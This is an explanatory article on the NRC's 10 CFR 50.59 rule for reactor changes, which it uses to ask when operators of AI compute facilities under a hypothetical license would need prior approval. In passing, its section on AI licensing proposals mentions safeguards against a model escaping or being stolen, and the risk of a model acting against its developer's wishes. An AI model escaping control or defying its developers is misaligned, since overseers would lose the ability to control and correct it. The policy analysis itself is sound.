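# The 10 CFR 50.59 Change Process and When Compute Operators Would Need Prior Approval

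## What a reactor license fixes and what a compute license might

10 CFR 50.59, section 50.59 in Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, governs changes to nuclear reactors. It lets the company that holds a reactor's license alter the plant, revise its procedures or run a new test without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, unless the change exceeds certain thresholds. The rule dates from 1962, according to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice of the rule's last major revision.

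AI policy researchers have proposed comparable approval schemes for AI, some of which would cover the large data centers where companies train it. The United States has no such license. If it adopted one, the drafters would soon have to decide which changes need prior approval, as 50.59 does for reactors, because data centers often change their equipment.

### The license and the documents behind it

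On April 28, 2026, the NRC issued a new license for Unit 1 of the St. Lucie plant in Florida. The NRC's *Subsequent Renewed Facility Operating License No. DPR-67* begins with the agency's findings, including that there is reasonable assurance that the owner, Florida Power and Light, can run the reactor without endangering the public. It then permits the company to operate the reactor and hold nuclear fuel, subject to conditions. One condition limits the core to 3,020 megawatts of heat. Others require the company to follow plans that the NRC approved separately for fire protection, physical security and cyber security. Another makes 50.59 part of the license. Initial licenses last 40 years and each renewal adds up to 20, according to the NRC's *License Renewal Background*. This license is the plant's second renewal and runs to March 1, 2056, eighty years after the first license.

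Those nine pages contain almost none of the plant's design. For that, the license refers to the safety analysis report, a much larger document that the applicant writes. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the report includes the reactor's design, data on the site, and hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. Under the older two-step procedure, which most of today's operating plants went through, the applicant submits one version to get permission to build and a final version, with operating and emergency procedures, to get permission to operate. NRC staff review the application, and so does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group that advises the agency's commissioners.

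Most of the argument in a plant's final safety analysis report rests on its analysis of accidents. For each accident, such as a break in a coolant pipe, engineers calculate what would happen to three barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment. They then calculate the radiation dose people would receive and compare it with a limit. The industry's handbook for the rule, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (NEI 96-07, 2000), treats "consequences" in 50.59 as meaning only dose. The owner has to keep the report current as the plant changes, which is why the rule refers to the "final safety analysis report (as updated)".

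Technical specifications turn that analysis into operating limits. They are part of the license, so only an amendment can change them. Under the eCFR's *Technical specifications* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), an applicant derives them from the safety analysis report, and they fall into several categories. A safety limit bounds an important quantity, such as pressure or temperature, to protect one of the barriers. If the reactor exceeds it, the operators must shut down and may not restart until the NRC authorizes it. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of working equipment with which the plant may run. For example, if the analysis of a pipe break relies on an emergency pump, the specifications require the pump to be in working order, set a schedule for testing it, and state what the operators must do when it fails, which may mean shutting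 down. Other specifications cover design features whose alteration would significantly affect safety, and administrative matters such as record-keeping.

A license amendment is a formal change to any of this. If Florida Power and Light wanted to run St. Lucie above 3,020 megawatts, it would have to apply for an amendment, and the NRC's *Regulatory Process for Submitting/Reviewing Power Uprate Requests* sets out the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, and the public then has 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing. Staff review the application and any public submissions, record their findings in a safety evaluation, and approve or deny the request. According to the eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*, the considerations that govern a first license also apply to an amendment, as far as they fit, and a "material alteration" of the plant can require a new construction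 permit as well. The NRC also decides whether the amendment raises a "significant hazards consideration", meaning a significant rise in the probability or consequences of an accident, a new kind of accident, or a significant loss of safety margin. If it does, the agency must give notice of its proposed action before acting.

By April 2026 St. Lucie's technical specifications had reached Amendment No. 256, or about five amendments a year over the fifty years since the first license. The plant's staff made any other changes in that time without an amendment.

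### Why the NRC does not approve every change

Over a plant's life of sixty or eighty years, its staff replace pumps, valves and instruments, rewrite procedures, and redo old calculations on newer computers. Many of these things appear in the safety analysis report. A regulator could control such changes by freezing the report, and a provision for very old plants comes close to doing so. Where a license designates no technical specifications, the regulation treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications, so the license holder would need an amendment to depart from any of it.

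The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that, before 1999, even the ordinary rule made companies prepare, and the NRC review, amendment requests for many changes with little or no effect on the plant. It also said that some companies dropped beneficial changes once they learned they needed an amendment. The institute represents the industry, which had an interest in a looser rule, but the NRC did loosen the rule in 1999 to allow changes with minimal effects on safety without prior approval.

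The Atomic Energy Act, the statute behind all reactor licenses, requires an amendment for significant changes, as the NRC acknowledged in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, its 2026 proposal to revise 50.59. The Act gives the agency wide discretion to define "significant", and the agency has done so in that rule. The licensee decides first, comparing each proposed change with the safety analysis report and, where necessary, testing it against eight written criteria. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* requires the licensee to keep a written evaluation of why a change needed no amendment and to send the NRC a summary report at least every 24 months. The NRC therefore learns of these changes, but often long after the work is finished.

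The Nuclear Energy Institute calls 50.59 a "threshold for regulatory review" and "not the final determination of safety". Under the institute's guide, engineers first establish that a change is safe and effective, then use 50.59 to find out whether the company may go ahead on its own judgment. An unsafe change should never get as far as the criteria, and a change that meets one of them may be safe but still needs the regulator's prior approval.

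The St. Lucie license has a separate rule, outside 50.59, for changes to fire protection. Florida Power and Light may make a change without prior NRC approval if its risk assessment puts the increase in the frequency of core damage below one in ten million per year and the increase in the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity below one in a hundred million per year, provided that safety margins and layers of defense remain sufficient. Exceeding these limits would not by itself make the reactor dangerous. A change that increased the frequency of core damage by twice the limit might well win approval, but the NRC would want to check the calculation first.

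Until 1999, the rule's term for a change that needed NRC approval was an "unreviewed safety question", which sounds like a doubt about safety. The NRC dropped the phrase in that year's revision because it confused the question of whether a change is safe with the question of who has to approve it.

### The computing side

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Engineers rate a chip by its peak throughput, the most arithmetic operations it can perform per second (FLOP/s). A cluster is a group of accelerators that can work together on one job, and the network fabric is the set of links and switches that connects them. For large jobs, the fabric matters as much as the chips, because accelerators must constantly exchange partial results and sit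 idle while they wait for data.

The largest such job is usually a training run, in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The size of a run is its total number of operations, measured in FLOP, while the speed of the hardware is measured in FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster of 100,000 peaks at 10^20 FLOP/s. If the cluster sustains 40 percent of that, it finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that policy proposals often use as a threshold, in about 29 days. A quarter of the chips would finish the same run in just under four months, so neither the size of a run nor the size of the building determines the other.

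Florida Power and Light answers to the NRC for both its equipment and how it uses that equipment. In computing, the operator that runs the data center and its chips is often a different company from the developer that trains the model, so these responsibilities can be divided. Google is both operator and developer for its Gemini models, while Anthropic has trained its Claude models on machines that belong to Amazon and Google. An operator that rents out a cluster knows how many accelerators it has and how it connected them, but may know little about what a customer's job computes, while the customer has no control over the data center. A license could bind either company, and the choice affects what counts as a change. An inspector can see new chips when an operator installs them, but a developer might be able to start a training run ten times larger than the last without any change to the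 hardware.

### Proposals to license AI

No US law requires a license for frontier compute facilities, the data centers that train and run the most capable models, though such a license has been proposed. Their operators need the same permits as any other large industrial site. Singapore has a data-center licensing bill.

The best-developed proposals concern models more than buildings. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines "approval regulation", in which a developer must demonstrate a product's safety through testing and analysis before the government clears it. The paper draws on three US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through successive stages of testing. The NRC pairs a construction permit with an operating license and requires built-in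 features against accidents. For those features, the paper suggests AI equivalents such as air-gapping (keeping a system off outside networks) and measures against the escape or theft of a model. Developers would need approval to train a model, to release its weights and to offer access to it through an online interface.

They focus mainly on whether such a scheme would survive in court, and they think it would if Congress passed a new statute to authorize it. They also note that the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware, while the status of model software is unsettled. If they are right, a license for buildings would stand on firmer legal ground than a license for models. They worry most that an agency's procedures may be too slow for the thing it regulates.

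Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes oversight that applies more directly to data centers. Companies would at first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment (Belfield cites the safety cases that nuclear plants require), and eventually need approval before starting. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centers, and inspectors might check the chips for tampering. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate the newest accelerators. The plan built partly on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

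Belfield argues that nuclear regulation is a useful model for AI because frontier training is physical, scarce and expensive, so a government can detect and count it. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield projects that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP, possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power. A regulator could write the configuration of such a site into a license, much as the NRC wrote 3,020 megawatts into St. Lucie's, and would have a fair chance of noticing a departure from it. This is the strongest point in favor of the comparison, but it holds only while the most capable models need such sites. Belfield concedes that failing scaling trends, much better algorithms or training spread across many locations would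 weaken it.

The strongest objection to applying 50.59 to compute is that nobody has a safety analysis for a cluster. When a utility replaces a pump, its engineers can recalculate the pressure in the containment and the radiation dose at the site boundary. There is no accepted way to calculate, from a number of accelerators, the chance that a model trained on them will help someone build a weapon, or act against its developer's wishes. Belfield treats training compute as a proxy for risk, which governments use because they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it. A proxy is adequate for deciding who needs a license, but it works less well for judging changes, because 50.59 compares each change with an analysis the regulator has already accepted. Without that analysis, a phrase like "more than a minimal increase" has no baseline.

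That objection is more serious than the one about slowness. If approval takes months, it matters more that the rule requires it for the right changes and no others. A compute operator may swap accelerators, add a data hall, rewire the network fabric and take on a new customer's training run within a year, and the rule would have to specify which of those changes need prior approval.

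## How a proposed change is screened

Before comparing a proposed change with the eight criteria of 50.59, a reactor's staff decide whether the rule governs the change (applicability) and whether the change could harm something the safety analysis depends on (screening). Most licensees use the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide, according to the NRC's inspection manual chapter *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001). In *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), the NRC endorsed the November 2000 version as an acceptable but not compulsory way to comply, and warned that the guide's worked examples might not suit every plant.

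### Whether the rule applies

A change to the technical specifications always requires an amendment, so the staff need not apply the eight criteria to it. A single project can need both an amendment and a 50.59 review. In an example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a plant adds components, reroutes a good deal of piping and changes the settings at which its protection system acts. The settings are in the technical specifications, so changing them requires an amendment. The rest of the work, including any effect on what the operators have to do, still falls under 50.59.

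The rule also does not apply where another regulation has more specific criteria. Section 50.54 has its own tests for changes to quality assurance, security and emergency plans, and section 50.46 covers the methods for calculating a loss-of-coolant accident. Fire protection used to fall under both 50.59 and a condition in the plant's license, and people disagreed about which one governed. Under the institute's guide, the license condition governs, and 50.59 applies only if a fire-related change affects some other part of the design. The rule also excludes managerial procedures, even where the safety analysis report describes them, so a plant can revise its training program or retitle a position under its quality assurance program alone.

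Maintenance is probably the exclusion that matters most from day to day. It means work that restores equipment to its designed condition, such as troubleshooting, calibration, refurbishment, or replacing a part with an identical one. The NRC suggests asking whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. If it will, the work falls under the maintenance rule (10 CFR 50.65), which requires the licensee to assess and manage the risk of the work.

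Maintenance crews often need temporary alterations, such as scaffolding, lead shielding, or a jumper wire across two terminals. These alterations and the work they support are exempt from 50.59 review. But if the staff expect an alteration to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power, they have to review it under 50.59 before they install it, as if it were permanent. If it meets any of the eight criteria, the plant needs the NRC's approval to keep it for longer than 90 days, according to *Industry Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide 1095* (Pietrangelo, 2000), a letter from the institute's director of licensing.

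The maintenance exemption does not cover temporary changes unrelated to maintenance or temporary measures that compensate for degraded equipment. It also ends if crews decide partway through a job not to restore the original design. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1095, Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2000) applied the rule from the time of that decision.

50.59 reviews used to cover a modification's design, installation and follow-up testing. Pietrangelo argued that installing a modification poses the same kind of risk to the plant as ordinary maintenance. The guide therefore moved installation under the maintenance rule and left 50.59 to cover how the plant runs once the change is in place. Some modifications take more than one outage to finish, with the hardware installed during one and the wiring during the next. The NRC treats the half-finished state as a temporary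 alteration, so the 90-day limit applies to it.

The NRC notes that research reactor operators cannot use a maintenance risk assessment in place of a 50.59 review of a temporary alteration, because research reactors are not subject to the maintenance rule. The maintenance exemption works only because another rule covers the risk, so a compute license that exempted maintenance would need a similar rule.

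### Design functions and adverse effects

Everything else goes to screening. The eCFR defines a change as a "modification or addition to, or removal from," the plant or its procedures that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. For example, an emergency pump's design function is to deliver enough water after a pipe break. Switching the pump from automatic to manual starting changes how that function is controlled, even if the pump itself stays the same. The evaluation is the calculation showing that the water would remove enough heat. Such calculations are part of the facility under the rule, so an engineer who revises one may be making a change without altering any equipment.

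In 2000, the institute and NRC staff disagreed over how much "design function" should cover. The institute's February draft limited it to functions on which the safety analyses rely, together with functions that support or affect them. NRC staff thought this was too narrow. Their April draft proposed covering everything an item is described as doing in the safety analysis report, including when and how it does it, and they wanted a full evaluation of any change to a described function. Pietrangelo replied that companies would have to write and file many evaluations of changes that clearly met none of the criteria, because many items in the report play no part in the safety case.

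The November guide ties the term "design function" to the plant's design bases, which are the specific functions that equipment has to perform and the values that bound its design. A design function is a design-basis function described in the safety analysis report, or any other function described there that supports or affects one. It includes the conditions under which the equipment has to work, such as its response time. Equipment that isn't classified as safety-related can also have a design function, because it can affect a safety system. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a heat exchanger with no safety role. If a plant puts more heat through it, the cooling system may have less capacity left for safety equipment. The NRC warns that someone who screens a change only by searching the text of the safety analysis report may miss effects like this.

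Under the guide, a change with any adverse effect on a design function "screens in" for a full evaluation, even if it also has beneficial effects. A change that has no effect on a design function, or only improves it, "screens out". Pietrangelo reasoned that a neutral or beneficial change cannot raise the likelihood of a malfunction, worsen the consequences of an accident or otherwise meet the criteria, so a full evaluation would be wasted effort.

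Some changes screen in even though they may look harmless. Any alteration to a design basis limit for one of the barriers around the radioactive material screens in, even a tightening, because the criterion for those limits covers any limit that is "exceeded or altered". Engineers also treat a change as adverse if it replaces the basic means of performing or controlling a function, for example by switching from analog to digital controls or from automatic to manual action.

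The size of the harm does not matter at this stage. Pietrangelo's example is an emergency diesel generator, which powers the plant when outside power is lost. The generator starts in 10 seconds, and the analysis of emergency cooling assumes that it starts within 12. A new relay that delays the start to 12 seconds screens out, because the analysis is still valid. A relay that delays it to 13 seconds screens in, even if the engineers have already rerun the analysis and found that the plant meets every limit. The company then uses the new analysis as evidence in the full evaluation, where it decides whether the increase is large enough to need approval.

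The 12-second figure came from the safety analysis, and the operator could use the two seconds of slack below it without prior NRC approval. A company that wants freedom to make changes later therefore has a reason to include generous assumptions in the original analysis, if the NRC will accept them.

NRC staff had also wanted a stricter test here. Under their April draft, a change would have gone to a full evaluation whenever the licensee needed an engineering assessment or a revised analysis to tell whether it was adverse. Pietrangelo objected that almost every change involves some engineering assessment, so the proposal would have abolished screening. The 2001 inspectors' manual is closer to the institute's view, but it puts the burden on the licensee. If the licensee cannot conclude that a change has no adverse effect, or if the change takes the plant outside its existing analyses, the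 licensee has to evaluate it.

The regulation's definition of a change does not include the word "adverse." An anonymous commenter pointed this out after the NRC published a draft revision of its guidance in December 2016, and asked the agency to require an evaluation for every modification to equipment needed for a design function. The NRC declined, reasoning that the extra evaluations would always show that the licensee needed no amendment. That is right as long as the engineers have judged a modification's effect correctly, but an evaluation would also have put their reasoning into a record that the rule requires the licensee to keep.

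### A relay, a valve and a round of inspections

The Nuclear Energy Institute illustrates screening with examples of small, routine changes. In one, plant staff want to replace a relay (an electrically operated switch) with one that is not equivalent. The relay is part of the circuit that shuts down an emergency diesel generator if it spins too fast. The safety analysis report does not mention the relay, but that alone is not a reason to screen out the change. The report does describe the shutdown circuit and the generator, so the engineers have to consider the new relay's effect on both. If it does not adversely affect their design functions, the change screens out.

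Another example is a valve that blocks a flow path when the path is not in use. The safety analysis report describes the valve as locked closed, and the plant proposes to remove the lock and rely on its procedures to keep the valve closed. The valve's design function is still to stay closed, but the method of performing it would change from a physical lock to an administrative control. The change therefore screens in, and the company has to write a full evaluation, even though that evaluation may well find that the risk is tiny.

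The third change is a plant's proposed move from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. Operators make an inspection round in the middle of each shift, so the rounds would come every 6 hours instead of every 4. The safety analysis report assumes that a ruptured high-energy pipe, which carries hot or pressurized fluid, could go unnoticed for 4 hours before an operator found it on a round. Under the new schedule it could go unnoticed for 6, so the change screens in, although the rule does not cover shift staffing itself. By the reasoning in the diesel example, the same schedule would screen out at a plant whose analysis had assumed 6 hours or more.

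Many replacements never raise such questions because the new part is equivalent to the old. An identical part counts as maintenance. An equivalent part differs in some respect but does not change the design function, and engineers compare the two parts to justify screening the change out. The institute gives the example of bolts that hold a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to relieve pressure. The replacement bolts are made of a different material and have fewer threads, but they have the same strength and load capacity, and the disk still bursts at the same pressure. Equivalence depends on what the part does in the safety analysis. Few of a bolt's properties matter to a rupture disk, but engineers have more to compare when a component's performance matters more to the analysis.

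A part that differs more can also screen out. The institute describes a plant that replaces one type of drain valve with another because the old type tends to leak. The design changes, but the new valve keeps the system sealed when closed at least as well as the old one did. The company updates the safety analysis report to show the new valve and does not have to report an evaluation.

Changes to calculations can be harder to screen than changes to hardware. Suppose a plant calculated the energy released by a steam line break with the reactor at 105 percent of its rated power, to leave room for a future increase in output. It later gives up on the increase and reruns the calculation at 100 percent. In the institute's first version of this case, the power level is an input and not part of the method, so engineers screen the change like a change to the plant itself. In the second version, which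 concerns a loss of coolant, some assumptions in the original analysis were not cautious enough, and the NRC accepted the analysis only because the higher power made up for them. The 105 percent is then part of the method, so the change screens in as a change of method. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer would have to know why the NRC accepted the original calculation.

### Tests and experiments

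The rule treats "tests or experiments not described" in the safety analysis report separately from changes. The eCFR text defines these as activities in which staff use or control equipment outside the bounds of its design, or in a way inconsistent with the report's analyses and descriptions. The clause can therefore apply when nobody has modified anything. A compute rule would need an equivalent clause to cover a developer who starts a much larger training run on the same hardware.

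The Nuclear Energy Institute lists tests that would screen in if the safety analysis report did not describe them. They include injecting hydrogen into the coolant of a boiling-water reactor to reduce cracking, running the reactor with trial fuel assemblies, and testing emergency cooling flow in a way that affects the system's ability to remove heat from the core. Tests that screen out include gathering information without interfering with the equipment and measuring the heat balance in parts of the plant outside the reactor systems. A test that the report does not describe can also screen out if a described test bounds it, or if staff isolate the affected equipment from the rest of the plant.

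The report's description of a test covers only that test, so the NRC requires an evaluation if a plant wants to run it differently. Tests that support maintenance are exempt, as is the maintenance itself.

### Records and reports

Licensees must keep a written evaluation of each change, test or experiment that screens in and goes ahead without an amendment, and must report these to the NRC at least every 24 months. The eCFR text requires the report to describe each one briefly and summarize its evaluation. For new plants under a combined license, which covers both construction and operation, reports are due every six months from the license application until the NRC finds that the finished plant may operate.

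The company must keep records of changes to the facility until the license ends, including any renewal. At St. Lucie, the company would have to keep the file on a pump modified in 2026 until 2056 if the plant runs to the end of its current license. It must keep records of changes to procedures, and of tests and experiments, for only five years, so the file on a change in operators' rounds could be gone while the new schedule was still in force.

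Licensees do not have to report changes that screen out, and the rule does not require a record of the screening. Under the institute's guide, they should still document their reasons, including the basis for finding no adverse effect, in proportion to the safety significance of the change. They typically keep this paperwork with the engineering file for the change. If the change affects something described in the safety analysis report, the NRC may still learn of it from the report's next update, but the update need not include the screening argument.

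The commenter who objected to the "adverse" test also wrote that companies never evaluate the vast majority of engineering changes subject to 50.59, and that NRC oversight did not extend to screenings. The NRC disputed only the claim about oversight, citing an inspection procedure under which inspectors consider reviewing 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 screenings or applicability decisions. Inspectors therefore check only a sample of screenings. If a company wrongly screens out a change outside that sample, its two-yearly report to the NRC will not include a summary of the change, and the NRC may have no reason to look for the file.

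## The eight criteria and the meaning of "more than minimal"

Once a change screens in, the company's engineers write an evaluation that tests it against the eight criteria in paragraph (c)(2) of 50.59. If the change meets even one of them, the company needs a license amendment. In paraphrase, these are changes that would:

- (i) raise the frequency of an accident already in the safety analysis report by more than a minimal amount;
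- (ii) raise the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions by more than a minimal amount;
- (iii) raise the consequences of an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount;
- (iv) do the same for the consequences of a malfunction;
- (v) create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report;
- (vi) create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
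- (vii) exceed or alter a design basis limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- (viii) depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes and that supports the plant's design bases or safety analyses.

The company can start work while it waits for the amendment. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide, a company implements a change when it puts the new equipment into service. It may therefore design, install and test a modification beforehand, as long as those steps do not need approval themselves. The NRC accepted this in its 1999 notice but added that the company does so at its own risk, because the agency may reject the change.

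The regulation does not define "minimal". Before 1999, a company needed approval if a probability or consequence "may be increased". When the NRC relaxed that test, it wanted the new threshold to be substantially lower than the "significant increase" that marks an amendment as a significant hazards consideration. It reasoned that a minimal increase would not have changed its original decision to license a plant, because it had judged accident frequencies only in broad classes and had set its dose limits cautiously. Plants must still meet engineering codes and the NRC's general design criteria.

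### Frequency and likelihood

Criterion (i) concerns how often an accident happens. Industry standards sort accidents into broad classes: those a plant can expect about once a year, those it can expect once in its lifetime, and "limiting faults", which are not expected to happen but could release a great deal of radioactivity. Moving an accident into a more frequent class is always a more than minimal increase, but because the classes are wide, an increase within a class can be more than minimal too.

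Engineers usually decide by judgment whether an increase is more than minimal. Under the institute's guide, an increase counts only if they can discern it and attribute it to the change. If the uncertainties are too large for them to reasonably conclude that the frequency has gone up, they may treat the effect as negligible.

When engineers do calculate an accident's frequency, the guide allows a change without approval if the frequency either rises by no more than 10 percent or stays below one in a million per year. A frequency of one in 10,000 per year could rise to 1.1 in 10,000. An accident with a frequency of one in 10 million per year could become nine times as frequent, because it would still be under one in a million.

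Under criterion (ii), the calculated likelihood of a malfunction can double without prior approval. According to the guide, both this figure and the 10 percent limit are consistent with a 1998 NRC report on using risk information in 50.59. The doubling limit applies to whatever the company is changing, so if it replaces one component, the likelihood that the component fails can double. If the change affects the whole emergency power system, doubling its likelihood of failure would probably raise the frequency of a station blackout, in which the plant loses its alternating-current power, by more than 10 percent. The change would then need approval under criterion (i).

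Some changes are more than minimal regardless of the calculated result, such as those that reduce the redundancy or independence of safety equipment or push stresses past what the engineering code allows. Other changes usually pass, such as adding a drain line that operators can isolate, or replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one that meets the same requirements. Replacing an automatic action with a manual one always requires an evaluation, but it can still pass. The company has to write the action into its procedures and training, show that operators can finish it in time under the expected workload, and consider whether they could recover from a credible mistake.

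The guide also allows but does not require a company to use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of the plant that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The NRC's 1999 notice did not require calculations either, because the standard is qualitative, and the agency was not yet willing to accept PRA results under 50.59.

Because calculation is optional, companies have an odd incentive not to do it. Suppose a change would raise the frequency of a pipe break by 12 percent. A company that calculates this figure needs approval unless the break is extremely rare, but one that relies on judgment might reasonably decide that the increase is within the uncertainty of the estimate and go ahead without approval.

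### Radiation dose

Criteria (iii) and (iv) cover radiation doses to the public and control room operators from accidents and malfunctions. The company uses its own calculated doses, even where the NRC has run a separate check. The regulations limit the thyroid dose at the site boundary to 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the whole-body dose for control room operators to 5 rem. The NRC's Standard Review Plan, which its staff use to review applications, has lower guideline values for some of the more likely accidents, including 75 rem to the thyroid for a fuel-handling accident and 30 rem for the rupture of a steam generator tube.

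An increase in dose is minimal if it is no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and the new dose does not exceed the guideline for that accident. If D is the current dose, L the limit and G the guideline, the highest dose a company can reach without approval is the smaller of D + 0.1 × (L − D) and G.

If a plant's calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident is 50 rem, the gap to the 300 rem limit is 250 rem, so the company may add up to 25 rem. A change that raises the dose to 70 rem adds 20 rem and stays under the 75 rem guideline, so the company needs no approval.

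At another plant, the same accident gives a dose of 25 rem, and a change would raise it to 65 rem. The gap to the guideline is 275 rem, so the company may add 27.5 rem without approval, for a total of 52.5 rem. The change would add 40 rem, so it needs approval, even though 65 rem is under the guideline and lower than the dose the first plant reached without approval. The 10 percent test limits the size of each change, so the second plant could reach 65 rem in two smaller ones.

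The permitted increase shrinks as a plant gets closer to a limit. If the dose to control room operators is 4 rem, the company can add only 0.1 rem, so a ventilation change that would bring the dose to 4.5 rem needs approval. For plants that were already above a guideline when the rule took effect, the NRC allows an increase of 0.1 rem, which it considers within the error of the calculation. A plant with a calculated dose of 77 rem from a fuel-handling accident could go to 77.1 rem without approval, but not to 77.2.

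Some commenters on the 1999 rule wanted companies to be allowed to go up to the regulatory limit, and others suggested 20 percent of the gap to that limit. The NRC rejected the limit as the threshold because it wanted to be able to check a company's review before a large increase took effect.

### New kinds of accident and malfunction

Criterion (v) covers changes that could create an accident of a different type from those the safety analysis report evaluates. The new accident has to be about as likely and as serious as those in the report, so one that would take several independent failures does not qualify. For example, plants with steam generators analyze the rupture of a single tube, but the rupture of several at once may be too improbable for the design basis. A change that made a multiple-tube rupture credible could create an accident of a different type. A new cause of an accident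 already in the report is not a different type of accident, but it may raise that accident's frequency, which criterion (i) covers.

It can be hard to tell whether two accidents are of the same type. Under the institute's guide, an accident is not of a different type if the effects of one already in the report bound it. An example is a break in a small pipe, in an area where the report already covers a break in a larger one. The NRC endorses the guide but added a clarification in 2019, which it kept in the 2021 revision of its endorsement. The clarification says that engineers should group accidents by their effect on the plant, such as raising the pressure in the cooling system, and check whether the change would alter the most severe case. An accident is of a different type if it needs its own accident analysis rather than a revision of an existing one.

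Criterion (vi) depends on the result of a malfunction, not its cause. A replacement pump may be able to fail in ways the old one could not, but if the report already covers the pump's failure to run, the result is the same and the change does not meet this criterion. The guide contrasts this with adding a normally open vent line to the discharge of an emergency cooling pump. The line could allow voids to form in the system and stop it from working properly, which might be a new result.

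Engineers also have to look for changes that undermine an assumption in the analysis. Safety systems usually have two or more trains, which are duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the job. If the analysis treats the trains as independent and a change connects them, a single fault might disable more than one.

In 1999, one commenter asked the NRC to apply the "different result" test to accidents as well. The NRC declined because a change could then create a new type of accident without approval, as long as its result was familiar. That seemed inconsistent with the test for significant hazards, which covers any new or different kind of accident.

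### Limits on the barriers

Criterion (vii) protects the design basis limits of the three barriers around the radioactive material. Each limit is a number in the safety analysis report, such as the containment's design pressure, that directly determines whether a barrier will hold. Confidence in the barrier begins to fall at this limit, which is normally reached before the barrier would fail.

Criterion (vii) has no allowance for minimal increases, but it lets companies use the room below a limit. Suppose the limit on containment pressure is 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and the calculated peak in the worst accident is 45. A change that raised the peak to 49 would not meet the criterion, but one that raised it to 51 would.

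In 1999 the NRC gave an example of a larger change. A plant's safety analysis report states that its auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators in an emergency, deliver 700 gallons per minute. Tests show that the pumps can now deliver only 500. The company reruns its safety analyses by the same method, finds that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits, and decides to leave the pumps as they are. It has to write an evaluation and revise the report, but it does not need an amendment. The NRC accepted the loss of more than a quarter of the stated flow because the flow rate matters only through its effect on the barriers.

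A company may not change the limits themselves in either direction without approval. In an example from the institute's February 2000 draft, a company finds corrosion inside its plant's containment and proposes to lower the design pressure from 55 to 48 psig. The lower figure is more cautious, but the company still needs approval because the change is fundamental to the plant's design.

### Methods of evaluation

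Criteria (vii) and (viii) replaced an older criterion about reducing the "margin of safety", which people had interpreted in different ways. The NRC explained that a plant has margin both in the limits it must meet and in the cautious assumptions of the methods it uses to show that it meets them. Criterion (viii) protects the margin that comes from those assumptions.

A company can change a method without approval in two ways. It may revise elements of the method in its safety analysis report if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or it may switch to another method that the NRC has approved for the intended application. In its 2021 guidance, the NRC clarified that the two routes are separate, so a company cannot justify switching to an unapproved method by showing that the new results are conservative.

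Conservative here means closer to the limit. The containment discussed earlier has a limit of 50 psig and a calculated peak of 45. If the company revises its method and the peak comes out at 48, it needs no approval. The containment hasn't changed, and the company now has only 2 psi of room for later changes to the plant instead of 5. If the revised method gives 40, the company needs approval, because it would then have 10 psi of room, which it could use up under criterion (vii) by altering the plant without asking the NRC again.

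Results are essentially the same if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis. The guide's example is a calculation that gives answers less than 1 percent apart on a mainframe and a workstation. A change that makes the results more favorable by more than that margin needs approval, even if the change to the method looks small. For example, suppose a plant's earthquake analysis assumes a damping value of 0.5 percent for its piping (a measure of how quickly the pipes stop shaking). Raising the value to 2 percent would reduce the calculated stresses, so the company would need approval. If the NRC had already approved another method that allowed 2 percent under certain assumptions, the company could adopt that method, but only with all of its assumptions.

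Approval of a method for one use does not extend to others. If the NRC approved a computer code to calculate the stresses on components after a steam line break, a company needs separate approval to use that code to calculate the temperature inside the containment.

The criterion also applies when the new method is better. If an old calculation overstated the peak pressure and a modern one gives a lower, more accurate figure, the company has to seek an amendment or use a method the NRC has already approved.

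### The July 2026 proposal

Engineers test a change against each criterion separately, and a gain under one cannot make up for a loss under another. Suppose a change would make a pipe break 20 percent more frequent but halve the resulting radiation dose. Frequency multiplied by dose would fall by 40 percent, but the change would still need approval under criterion (i) unless the break was extremely rare.

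In July 2026, the NRC proposed to relax this for criteria (i) and (ii) and to give companies more freedom over methods under criterion (viii). These changes are a small part of a 553-page package that also covers reactor siting, construction and license renewal, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A May 2025 executive order had directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale.

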